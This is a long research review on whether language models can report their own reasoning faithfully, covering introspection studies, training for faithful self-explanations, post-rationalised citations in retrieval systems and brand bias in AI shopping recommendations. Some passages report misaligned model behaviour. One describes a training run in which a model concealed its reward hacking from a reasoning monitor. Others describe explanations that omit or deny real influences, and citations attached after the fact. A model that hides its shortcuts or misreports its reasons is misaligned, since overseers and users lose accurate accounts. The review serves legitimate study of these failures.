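The model lacks a readable record of its reasons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, contrasts language models with MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that followed written rules. Such a program can display the rule it has just applied, but a language model's activations contain no such rule.

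Outside tools can still extract some of the information. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translated activations into the words they incline a model to produce, tracked these words through each reasoning trace, and trained a classifier to separate faithful traces from unfaithful ones. The classifier's balanced accuracy averaged 0.749 for a Qwen3 model and 0.737 for Llama 3.1, where guessing would score 0.5. A language model that judged the Qwen3 traces from their text averaged only 0.575. The activations evidently contain clues to faithfulness that the text lacks, but this doesn't show that the model can report them.

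The conclusion is a claim about what models can do, so it has to be tested by experiment. If a model's explanation is only a guess from general knowledge, an outsider with the same knowledge should be able to guess the model's reasons just as well.

### Planting preferences in a model

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models preferences that no outsider could guess. They invented 100 shoppers with names such as Macbeth and assigned each a different kind of choice, for example between two condos or two refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes. For each attribute, the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. A shopper chooses the option with the higher score:

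score = w(1)·a(1) + w(2)·a(2) + … + w(5)·a(5)

Here w is the weight of an attribute and a is the option's value on it, rescaled so that floor area and ceiling height are comparable. In an invented example with two attributes, Macbeth's weights are −60 for ceiling height and +80 for natural light. A condo with values of 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.2 for natural light scores −38, and one with 0.3 and 0.6 scores 30, so Macbeth chooses the second.

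The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each shopper, without showing them the weights behind those choices. Each model then made 5,000 new choices, and the researchers used these to work out the weights it was using. They also asked each model to imagine being Macbeth and making such a choice, and to report only how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They did this in separate conversations, so the model could not infer the weights from its earlier choices.

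The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights that guided the choices.

| Preferences and stage of training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted preferences, guessed by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted preferences, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted preferences, after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
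| Ordinary preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Common sense can't explain the later reports, because the original models had the same general knowledge and their guesses, shown in the first row, were almost useless. For the third row, the researchers showed each model the correct weights for half the shoppers and tested it on the other half. Those correlations fall within the range that Morris and colleagues found for people. A correlation of 0.74 leaves about 45% of the variation in the weights unexplained.

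The last two rows cover 100 new shoppers with no planted preferences, so the models chose according to their own assumptions, for instance about which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. Training on reports helped here too. But these rows are weaker evidence of privileged access, because an outsider might also assume that Valjean would want the cheap cereal, and Plunkett and colleagues did not compare the reports with an outsider's guesses.

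They also leave open whether the models introspected at all. Training the models on choices may, as a side effect, have taught them to describe those choices correctly. The examples presented the model as Macbeth and included the condo it would choose, so it may have learned Macbeth's tastes as it would learn facts about a character in a novel, then used those facts both to choose and to describe its choices.

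The source of a model's knowledge about its reasons might not matter to a shopper. An assistant that could reliably report how much weight it gives to price and fragrance could explain its recommendations well. But every cause in the experiment was an attribute of the options and was named in the question, so the models did not have to report the effect of list order or a brand's fame.

### Describing activations in words

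*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model can describe its own activations, and whether it does so better than another model would. The activations came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Researchers had already identified many of its features, which are patterns of activation that respond to a recognizable kind of text. For example, a feature active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might be described as "city names".

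Li and colleagues trained several models to produce these descriptions. They inserted each feature into the model's input as a list of numbers, where a word would normally go, and asked what kind of text activates it. They then tested the models on features left out of the training and on whole activations, which mix many features. A language model graded each feature description against a reference description. The score for whole activations is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the real activity and the activity predicted from the description.

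| Model that writes the description | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, a copy of the target | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, the target's predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The copy of the target did better than a model almost nine times its size, which supports privileged access. But the target's predecessor did equally well, so the advantage is not unique to the target's copy. Much of it seems to come from using the same activation format as the target. When the researchers taught the 70B model to convert the target's activations into its own before training it on descriptions, its score on new features rose from 63.9 to 74.1. Li and colleagues report that the more closely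 a model resembles the target, the better it explains the target's features.

The experiment also doesn't closely match the case of a user asking "Why CeraVe?" The researchers gave the model the activation to describe, whereas a model explaining a recommendation would have to find the relevant activations among all the others. In another task, which is closer to the user's case, a model had to predict whether removing part of the input, such as a hint, would change the target's answer, and what the new answer would be. Li and colleagues found an advantage for self-explanation on this task too.

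### Injecting a concept

In the experiments described so far, the models learned through training to make such reports. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested models without training them for the task. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, then added it to the model's activations while the model processed a prompt unrelated to that concept. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether the model noticed one and what it was about.

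The most successful model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time when the injection was at the best layer and strength. It very rarely reported a thought when nothing had been injected. The prompt did not mention the concept, so an outsider who read only the prompt could not have named it. Barez and colleagues count such findings as the most direct evidence for privileged access.

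The model also succeeded only 20% of the time even though the prompt had warned it to look for something, and a model gets no such warning when something influences an ordinary recommendation.

### Other explanations of the positive results

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that this evidence does not establish introspection in a strong sense. For that, they say, a report must depend on internal states that cannot be worked out from the input (privileged access). It must also come from a second-order representation, meaning one about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". They give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become unusually large. Its reports could be very reliable, but they would come from a simple trigger rather than any monitoring.

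They think Lindsey's experiment falls short on the second condition. In every trial with an injection, someone had altered the activations and the model's state was unusual. A model that detected only the unusual state would have given the same answers. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. They used openly available models because outsiders cannot alter Claude's activations.

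Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when the only choices were "injection" and "nothing". But they also classified many of the obsession prompts as injections. When Singh and colleagues offered "manipulated prompt" as a third choice, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered "nothing". The team concludes that the models may be detecting only that something is odd.

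This result is evidence against the claim that models can recognize tampering, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can observe their own states. A prompt about an obsession presumably pushes the activations towards the concept much as an injection does, so a model that observed its activations might detect little difference between the two cases. Singh and colleagues accept that a real monitor could identify what a state contains without identifying where it came from. Detecting something unusual would also not explain how Claude named the concept. On that point they cite Lederman and Mahowald, who argue that models can detect that something unusual has happened but cannot identify the injected concept.

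Singh and colleagues also re-examined two experiments that they think fail the first condition. In one, by Ji-An and colleagues, a model read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with a label calculated from the model's own activations, and then predicted the labels of new sentences. The labels followed the meaning of the sentences, in this case whether the action was wrong, so success may not have required self-knowledge. When Singh and colleagues used labels based on an arbitrary pattern of activation, accuracy fell almost to what the model would get by always giving the more common label.

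The other experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, tested cases where the prompt contradicted a model's knowledge, for example by stating that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict which of three groups each case fell into, with the groups defined by how strongly the model's activations favoured each answer. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the true answer and 54% for the false one. A simple classifier that saw only the numbers the model uses to encode two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% and 55%. Doing the task therefore didn't require seeing any of the model's reasoning.

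These controls show that the models could have achieved the original successes without privileged access, but the controls don't rule out that the models had it. An arbitrary activation pattern may be hard to learn from a few examples, even for a model that can detect more meaningful patterns.

Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own responses, and found that each model did this better than another model could. This evidence has a similar weakness. Singh and colleagues point out that a model might succeed by working out the response internally and reporting the detail it was asked about. Predicting a response this way would not require access to the reasons behind it.

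Song and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues review, found that models were no better at predicting the sampling temperature of their own output than that of other models' output. Temperature is a hard test, however, because it takes effect after the model has calculated its scores for the possible next tokens. A model could detect it only indirectly, from how often the system had picked tokens with low scores. Failure on this test is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could report that price affected its recommendation.

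A more practical objection is that access may be of little use even where it exists. Barez and colleagues cite a finding by Karvonen and colleagues that AI agents predicted a model's response to a changed prompt no better with tools for reading its activations than with the transcript alone. The survey concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

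Singh and colleagues' second condition is stricter than faithfulness requires, since a report can name the right causes even if a simple trigger produced it. How a model produces its reports matters when someone wants to rely on them in untested cases. A model that has memorized its usual preferences will be wrong when something unusual determines its answer, but one that monitors its own decisions might not be.

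### Rewarding explanations that match behaviour

Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report lists of numbers. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* tries to improve ordinary written explanations by rewarding a model for mentioning a factor if and only if that factor changed its decision. In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The researchers then insert the word "secretly". If the model now answers that Jordan wanted to take credit, its explanation should mention the secrecy.

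The training is a form of reinforcement learning:

1. The model answers the question with and without the inserted word, which shows whether the word had any influence.
2. In a new context, the model receives the changed question and its own answer, and writes 16 explanations.
3. A program checks whether each explanation mentions the word. The reward is 1 if mention and influence agree, and 0 if they do not.
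4. The training program adjusts the weights to make explanations like the better-scoring ones more likely.

The inserted word changed the decision in half of the examples. A model that always or never mentioned the word would get an average reward of 0.5, with zero correlation between whether the word changed the decision and whether the model mentioned it.

The correlation started near zero for both models in the experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. After training, the correlation for inserted words was 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. If the errors were evenly divided between false mentions and omissions, a correlation of 0.54 would mean the explanation was right about the word in 77% of cases. For hints such as a teacher's opinion, the paper reports 0.66 and 0.61, but it gives the same figures for a different training method, so one pair may be an error.

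The other method trained the models to answer Yes or No when asked whether the inserted word had changed their decision. They learned to do this about as well, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.55 for inserted words. But when the same models explained their answers, they still did not mention the influence, and often wrote that the word had not affected the decision. A model can evidently learn to detect an influence without learning to mention it in its explanations. An explanation that omits a cause is therefore weak evidence that the model could not have reported it if asked directly.

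The reward for mentioning influential words also improved explanations on question sets outside the training data, with correlations of up to 0.69. The improvement transferred poorly from one kind of influence to another. Llama, trained on inserted words, reached only 0.18 on opinion hints. Training on hints did not help with inserted words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. A developer who wanted an assistant to disclose the effect of list position would probably have to suspect that effect beforehand and train the assistant on it.

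The explanations also became shorter, especially when the model mentioned no influence. That reduces the risk of a false mention but gives the reader less information. The program used to detect mentions matched only forms of the inserted word, so it would have missed a paraphrase such as "without telling anyone".

A more serious problem is that, before training began, the researchers recorded which words influenced the model's decisions. Training can change a model's decisions as well as its explanations, so a word that used to change an answer may no longer do so. The paper is inconsistent about whether its final scores use the old decisions or the new ones. If they use the old ones, a high score could mean that the model has learned to explain decisions it would no longer make.

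### When behaviour changes after training

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied this problem directly. They recorded how Qwen3 8B answered questions with and without a cue, such as a hint in an exam question. They then trained the model on the question "If the cue were removed, how would the answer change?", using its recorded behaviour as the correct response. The training had two goals, which the researchers combined in one quantity to minimize:

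loss = error in the explanations + λ × change in the ordinary answers

The second term penalizes the model for drifting from its original answers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty reduced the drift but did not stop it, so in some cases the trained model behaved differently from the original. Its explanation could then match the old behaviour or the new, but not both.

The explanations mostly matched the new behaviour, although the training examples had described the old. Guo and colleagues call this effect introspective coupling. In cases where the two behaviours conflicted, the explanations matched the new one 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for moral judgments of stories told in the first or third person, and 63% for refusals of requests from users in different roles. The refusal task is the hardest of the three because a language model has to judge whether a freely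 written reply counts as a refusal. Without the penalty, the answers drifted further and the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

The researchers suggest that the model reuses the calculation behind its answer when it writes the explanation. To test this, they copied activations from one prompt into another at many points and measured the effect on the answer and the explanation. Changes that shifted the answer also shifted the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This is better evidence of a link between explanation and decision than accuracy alone, because a good guess about the answer need not depend on the same activations.

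The explanations also changed as the model learned new behaviour. In one test, the model learned answers to nonsense questions about invented subjects while it was learning to explain its answers to real ones. Nobody trained it to explain the nonsense answers, but it correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint in 90.5% of cases. In another test, the researchers added training on warm, empathetic replies, which makes models more inclined to agree with the user, and the explanations changed along with the behaviour. A company that updates its assistant often might therefore not have to collect new training examples after every update.

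The conditions for the effect are less clear. In one experiment, the explanations tracked current behaviour only if at least about 70% of the training examples agreed with that behaviour, and at 60% they were of little use. In another, all the training examples came from a Llama model, which agreed with the original Qwen in only 53% of cases. Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. The two results are hard to reconcile, unless random errors do more damage than another model's consistent behaviour. Guo and colleagues also report that varying the learning rate, which controls the size of each training adjustment, produced evidence against their account.

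Each model in the study learned to explain one kind of cue, and each question identified that cue, so the models did not have to find the cause themselves, as an assistant must when a user asks only "Why this one?"

### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can also make reports less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) described a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but does not solve the problem.

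According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted on the forum LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during the run. But features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

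These percentages are shares of the hacks, not of all the model's solutions. If the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, silent hacks would have become about four times as common, rising from 11 for every 100 hacks at the start to 46 for every 126 at the end. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks in its reasoning at the end, so the penalty made the traces less reliable, but they were still of some use.

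Google analysed a small training run in which the model was penalized for what it wrote in its reasoning, and its mentions of hacking declined. The run did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline, though it compares only two runs. Google cites this result as a reason for not penalizing what its models write in their reasoning.

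Unlike this penalty, the reward for faithful explanations compared the text with the model's behaviour on a changed question, so the model lost points if it left out an influential word. The penalty depended only on the text, so the model could avoid it by not mentioning the shortcut. Ordinary training on human preferences carries a similar risk, because the people comparing replies also judge only the text.

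## Whether a cited source was the source used

A citation is also an explanation, because a link after a sentence suggests that the sentence came from the linked page. For many people, it is the only explanation on the screen. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites Google's figure of more than 2 billion users for its AI Overviews. Each of these summaries comes with links that Google presents as the basis for the text.

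Few readers follow such links. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues watched 21 people with technical expertise ask questions of Google Search and one of three answer engines. Participants clicked about four links per question on Google and about one on the answer engines. When questions leaned towards an opinion they already held, they clicked about one citation for every two questions. One participant opened a source and found that it did not contain the statement linked to it. The statement was true, but the participant could not tell where the system had got it.

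### Correct citations and faithful ones

That participant had found a failure of citation correctness, because the cited document did not support the sentence beside it. Citation faithfulness means that the model relied on the cited document when it wrote the sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a model that is asked "What is the capital of Germany?", answers "Berlin" and cites a page.

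| | The model relied on the page | The model answered from its training |
|---|---|---|
| The page says Berlin is the capital | Correct and faithful | Correct but unfaithful |
| The page does not say so | Incorrect, though the page influenced the answer | Incorrect and unfaithful |

A page in the bottom row might describe Berlin's nightlife or its parliament without calling the city the capital. In the top row, the user sees the same answer and the same link in both cases, so they can't tell the cases apart by comparing the page with the sentence. Post-rationalization, settling on an answer first and attaching a source afterwards, can produce either of the cases on the right.

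Under Wallat and colleagues' stricter formal definition, a citation is faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. The bottom-left case is therefore unfaithful too. But a page can influence a sentence without supporting it, so it is clearer to ask about support and influence separately.

Some systems write the answer first and then search for pages to cite, so their citations cannot be faithful. When a model writes citations as part of its answer, they may be faithful, but they are not guaranteed to be.

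### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues reasoned that adding irrelevant text to the prompt should not change a faithful citation, provided the answer stays the same. They tested this on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to give answers with citations:

1. The model receives a question and five passages from Wikipedia, and writes an answer with citations.
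2. The researchers take a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different passage.
3. The model answers the question again, with the doctored passage in its prompt.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the doctored passage for that phrase.

The model cited the doctored passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalized, but that figure is the highest of three rates from a test with doctored passages, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

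The 12% also excludes cases in which the phrase did not reappear in the new answer. It is 116 out of 936, although the researchers had prepared 1,344 questions with a random doctored passage. If the 57% was calculated the same way, it would correspond to about 36% to 40% of all cases. Command R+ can also attach several citations to one phrase, so it may sometimes have added a citation to the doctored passage and kept the original one.

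### The same test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available 7-billion-parameter model. They doctored a passage by inserting four consecutive words from the model's own sentence. They also required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the doctored passage only by replacing its original citation.

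In their main example, Khan and Bhuyan asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly answered "Heath Ledger" and cited a passage from the article on Ledger. They then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, which mentions neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger passage was still in the prompt.

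To separate the effect of the planted words from that of editing the prompt, Khan and Bhuyan added a control in which they ran the same prompt without those words, and subtracted:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage, with the planted words) − P(model cites the passage, without them)

In the main version of the test, they planted the four words in a passage that the model had received but not cited for that sentence. The control rate in this version is zero by construction, because removing the words restores the original prompt. The model always chose the top-scoring token, so it would repeat its original answer and citation. The table shows the results for this version.

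| Dataset | Passages | Citations that moved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Other web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan also give a pooled rate of 10.7%, which they label exploratory. It does not match the table, where the counts add up to 170 of 1,987, or 8.6%. A simple average of the four rates is 10.2%. The variation between datasets matters more than any of these figures, since the rate for web pages was less than a third of the lowest rate for Wikipedia.

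The control made the biggest difference when the doctored passage was one that the model had already cited for another sentence. If any citation of that passage counts, the model cited it in 79% to 90% of cases. This high rate isn't evidence of widespread post-rationalization, because the researchers had selected passages that the answer already cited, which made the rate 100% without the planted words. A stricter count, which included only citations attached to the sentence that supplied the planted words, gave an attributable rate of 11% to 20%.

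The rate on Natural Questions was 14%, whereas Wallat and colleagues had found 57% on the same dataset. The difference is more likely to come from the model, the excluded cases, the one-citation rule or the choice of words to plant than from the control, because both figures are for relevant passages that the model had not cited, where the control rate should be close to zero.

### Rewarding only the answer

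Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other teams had trained from the same Qwen model. These agents learn to search, read and answer through reinforcement learning, which rewards final answers that match a reference. R-Search's training also rewards steps in its search, but none of the three agents is penalized for citing the wrong passage.

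The training did not make citations detectably more faithful. On Natural Questions, the agents' citations moved in 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of cases, compared with 14.0% for the original model. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points, such as a fall from 14% to 7%, but could easily have missed a fall to 10%. The only statistically significant change was a worsening on RAGTruth, where the rate was 5.9% for R-Search and 2.9% for the original model.

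These agents normally run their own searches over several turns, but Khan and Bhuyan gave them five fixed passages so that every model had the same evidence. This may explain why Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions. The results may not hold for agents that choose what to read.

Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the planting test to training and penalizing a model whenever its citation follows the planted words. But a model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore stray phrases at the end of a passage, without becoming any more likely to cite the passage it used.

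### What a moved citation shows

According to Khan and Bhuyan, four words were enough to make the model cite a source it had not used. The moved citation shows that matching words can determine which passage the model cites, but not where the name "Heath Ledger" came from in either run.

In the first run, the model may have taken the name from the Ledger passage and then chosen a citation by looking for matching words. Word matching would usually lead back to the passage that supplied the words, so the original citation could be faithful even if the model chose it this way. In the second run, the model had instructions to answer using only the passages, and the doctored one contained the words. Khan and Bhuyan concede that citing it could count as following instructions, and they did not check by hand how often this reading fits. The reading is somewhat plausible in their own example, because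 "Heath Ledger plays the" at the end of a passage about the Joker comes close to supporting the claim. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that their test assumes the inserted text does not change which documents the model relies on.

A citation that stays in place is also inconclusive. If a model answered from its training and then cited the passage with the most matching words, it would keep citing the Ledger passage while that passage matched best. The share of citations that move therefore measures how easily a few words can change which passage a model cites, but it is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of citations that are unfaithful.

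Changing the cited passage would be a more direct test. If a tester replaced Ledger's name in the passage with an invented one, a model that relied on the passage should change its answer or cite something else. If the model still answered "Heath Ledger" and cited the altered passage, the citation would be incorrect and probably unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues listed this as a condition of faithfulness but did not test it.

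Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, ran a similar test on legal reasoning. They asked seven open-weight models to decide cases and name the legal authority behind each decision, then replaced the authority in the prompt with another. The models named the right authority in 67% to 100% of replies. After the replacement, their decisions changed 30% to 77% of the time on two sets of court cases and 0% to 22% of the time on a third. An unchanged decision isn't always a failure, since two authorities can lead to the same outcome, but naming the right authority is weak evidence that the decision depended on it.

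Evidence from a model's internal activations supports the word-matching account, with some reservations. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a sentence containing the answer or a sentence of the same form about something else. They then copied activations from one run into the other to find which ones affected whether the model added a citation. Activations at the word "Uganda" in the question had a strong effect, while those at the answer had less effect than they had expected. The researchers conclude that the model cites largely because the same name appears in the question and the document, and that this process may run in parallel with the one that produces the answer.

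van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so the parallel process is a conjecture. Their choice of documents also favoured the finding about names. If the relevant sentence is about Uganda and the irrelevant one is about another country, the name is the main difference between them, and a careful reader would rely on it too. A sentence that mentions Uganda without naming its capital would be a better test of whether the model checks for more than the name.

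### Whether readers need more than a correct citation

A reader who opens the cited page and can judge its quality may only need the page to support the claim. If a reliable page says that Berlin is the capital of Germany, it supports that claim equally well whether the model got the fact from that page or from its training data.

Faithfulness matters more to readers who do not open the cited page or cannot judge it. They may take the link as a sign that the claim came from a trustworthy source, which is a mistake if the model wrote the claim from training. Wallat and colleagues make this argument about law and medicine, where documents are complex and a simple check may not be enough. They suggest that a model answering from training should cite itself or omit the citation.

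Checking every link would not reveal what the system left out. A model that has settled on an answer could cite one page that agrees with it and ignore three that disagree. The citation would be correct, but the reader would see only one side of the evidence. In Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' study, 19 of the 21 participants complained that answer engines picked information selectively from their sources. Faithful citations would not prevent this, because a model can rely on a single biased page and cite it faithfully, but they would show which page the answer relied on. Someone who wants an error corrected also needs to know where the answer came from, since editing the cited page may not change an answer that came from training.

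### Citations in commercial answer engines

Neither planting study tested a commercial answer engine. The test requires control over the passages the model reads, and in a public answer engine the company's software selects them. Outside audits have mostly measured correctness, which requires only the answer and the linked pages. Their results cannot show how many correct citations are faithful.

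*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with web search, from five companies, on 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A language model compared 761,495 citations with the pages they linked to and judged that 30.6% misrepresented the page, with rates for individual models between 12.3% and 44.9%. Most citations were either fully supported or not supported at all. The researchers could not retrieve the pages behind more than a third of the citations, so the true rates may differ.

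Two audits of AI Overviews found quite different rates of unsupported claims. Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. The pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%. Webb (2026) reported in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that a third of 4,876 claims lacked support. About 91% of the summaries in that audit answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Webb's company, Oumi, sells tools for building the kind of AI model that did the checking.

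Xu and colleagues audited answers to trending searches and checked claims against the text of the cited pages, whereas Oumi audited answers to difficult factual questions and checked claims only against the short extracts that Google's links pointed to. Webb acknowledges that outsiders cannot know what text Google's model received. An unsupported claim might therefore have come from another part of the page, or from a page that Google did not list.

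The source lists that companies make available do not establish whether a model used the sources it cited. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) examined responses captured in July 2026. For Perplexity and Gemini, every page listed as a search result was also a cited page, so the lists did not show whether the model had read anything else. On the ChatGPT site, only 5 of 604 cited addresses appeared among the 1,481 search results in the captured data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, by contrast, had found every cited page among the pages returned through OpenAI's API, so API records may not describe what happens on the site.

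The paper suggests that these systems produce their source lists along with the answer rather than simply recording what the model read. It quotes Google's statement that its models "identify more supporting web pages" while generating a response. That could equally describe post-rationalization or a model that searches again partway through an answer and uses what it finds.

*From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) compared the text of cited pages with the text of answers to estimate how much the pages shaped the answers. The average influence score was 0.27 for ChatGPT and 0.06 for both Google and Perplexity. A high score doesn't prove that the model used the page, because a page may resemble an answer that the model would have written without it.

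A page can also influence an answer without being cited. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited 3. It mostly cited pages that ranked high in its own search results. Among pages of equal rank, a brand's own pages had 1.71 times the usual odds of being cited, while pages comparing several products had about a third of the usual odds. A shopper might therefore see a link to CeraVe's website even though the recommendation depended more on a comparison of ten creams that ChatGPT read but did not cite.

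## Why an AI assistant recommends one product over another

Online shops and film services recommended products and explained why long before AI assistants did. A conventional recommender system scores the items in a catalogue for each user and displays the highest-scoring ones, sometimes with a line such as "because you watched Interstellar". Tintarev and Masthoff listed aims for such explanations that researchers still use, including transparency (showing how the system works), scrutability (helping users notice when the system is wrong), trust, persuasiveness, satisfaction and efficiency.

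These aims can conflict. Praising a cream's texture may persuade a shopper to buy it, but it won't help them notice that the system wrongly treated a gift they once bought as a sign of their own taste. The explanation "Because you bought a baby moisturizer in March" would reveal the mistake but might lose the sale.

A language model can also be asked to make a recommender more transparent without being given any information about the system. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) used a film recommender that records a path for each choice, such as one linking *Interstellar*, which the user had watched, to the recommended film, *Dark Water*, because both are dramas. A language model explained the recommendations under 18 different prompts. Eleven prompts left out the path, and five of those still told the model that its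 goal was to make the system more transparent. People and language models then rated the explanations, and neither group could reliably spot false content.

### Explaining a choice that another system made

RecGPT is a recommender system on the home page of the Chinese shopping app Taobao. The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a process in which different components choose and explain:

1. A language model reads a compressed history of the user's purchases, searches and favourites, and writes a profile of their interests.
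2. A second language model uses the profile to predict what kinds of item the user may want.
3. A retrieval system finds matching products, also taking into account what users with similar behaviour liked.
4. Taobao's existing ranking software orders these products and selects the ones to display.
5. A third language model writes explanations from the user's interests and the recommended items.

The technical report's overview does not list ranking scores or criteria among the third model's inputs. The explanations are also stored for reuse, so they are unlikely to reflect the ranking calculated for a particular visit.

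"You enjoy camping" could be a faithful account of how a tent became a candidate, because the interest profile affects retrieval, but it can't explain why the ranking software put that tent above other tents. If the deciding factor was price or past sales, a model that receives only interests and items can't identify it. In a live comparison with the previous system, RecGPT raised the click-through rate by 6.33%, but that figure reflects the whole process and doesn't measure whether the explanations were accurate.

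An AI assistant often chooses a product and explains the choice in a single run, so its explanation could in principle draw on whatever determined the choice. Judging whether it does requires knowing what influences the choice.

### Ten products with identical specifications

Chu and Hou measured several of these influences in GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They gave each model a list of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. They discarded any invented name that returned more than 100 Google results or that a model seemed to recognize. All ten products had the same ingredients, price, rating and number of reviews.

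The models picked the real brand in all 670 valid trials, which covered moisturizers, exfoliants, sunscreens and cleansers in English and Chinese. A model that ignored brand names would have picked it about 10% of the time. A smaller test with USB cables and batteries gave the same result.

The real brand lost most of this advantage once the products differed. When an invented brand had clearly better specifications, the models chose the real one only about 3% of the time. The invented brand won 6% of the time when the ratings were equal and 64% when its rating was about 0.1 stars higher. Chu and Hou drew a straight line between these two results and estimated that a 0.075-star advantage would give the invented brand even odds. By the same method, they estimated that a price 7.3% lower or 1.6 times as many reviews would also be enough.

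The 0.075 figure is an average across models with very different results. At the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT, 83% with Gemini and 22% with Claude. Claude's figure levelled off at 42.5%, so no rating advantage tested gave the invented brand a 50% chance with that model.

In another experiment, with 14,395 trials, Chu and Hou varied the product data, the order of the list and the brand, then calculated how much of the variation in rank each one explained:

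share explained = variation in rank due to the factor / total variation in rank

Product data (rating, price and reviews) accounted for 82.4%, list position for 6.5% and brand for 1.2%. These shares depend on how much the researchers varied each factor. The share for product data was large because products with very good data came first and those with very poor data came last or nearly last, whatever their brand. Among products with middling data, the real brand had an average rank of 1.5 and the invented brands 5.6. Brand can therefore have little effect across a whole experiment and still decide the outcome when the products are alike.

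If ten products have identical specifications, a specification such as "it is fragrance-free" can't explain why the model recommended one over the others. A faithful explanation must mention the brand or something the model had learned about it. Chu and Hou note that their brand factor covers everything in the training text about a brand, including endorsements. "Dermatologists recommend it" might therefore be part of the real reason, even if the list in the prompt never mentioned dermatologists.

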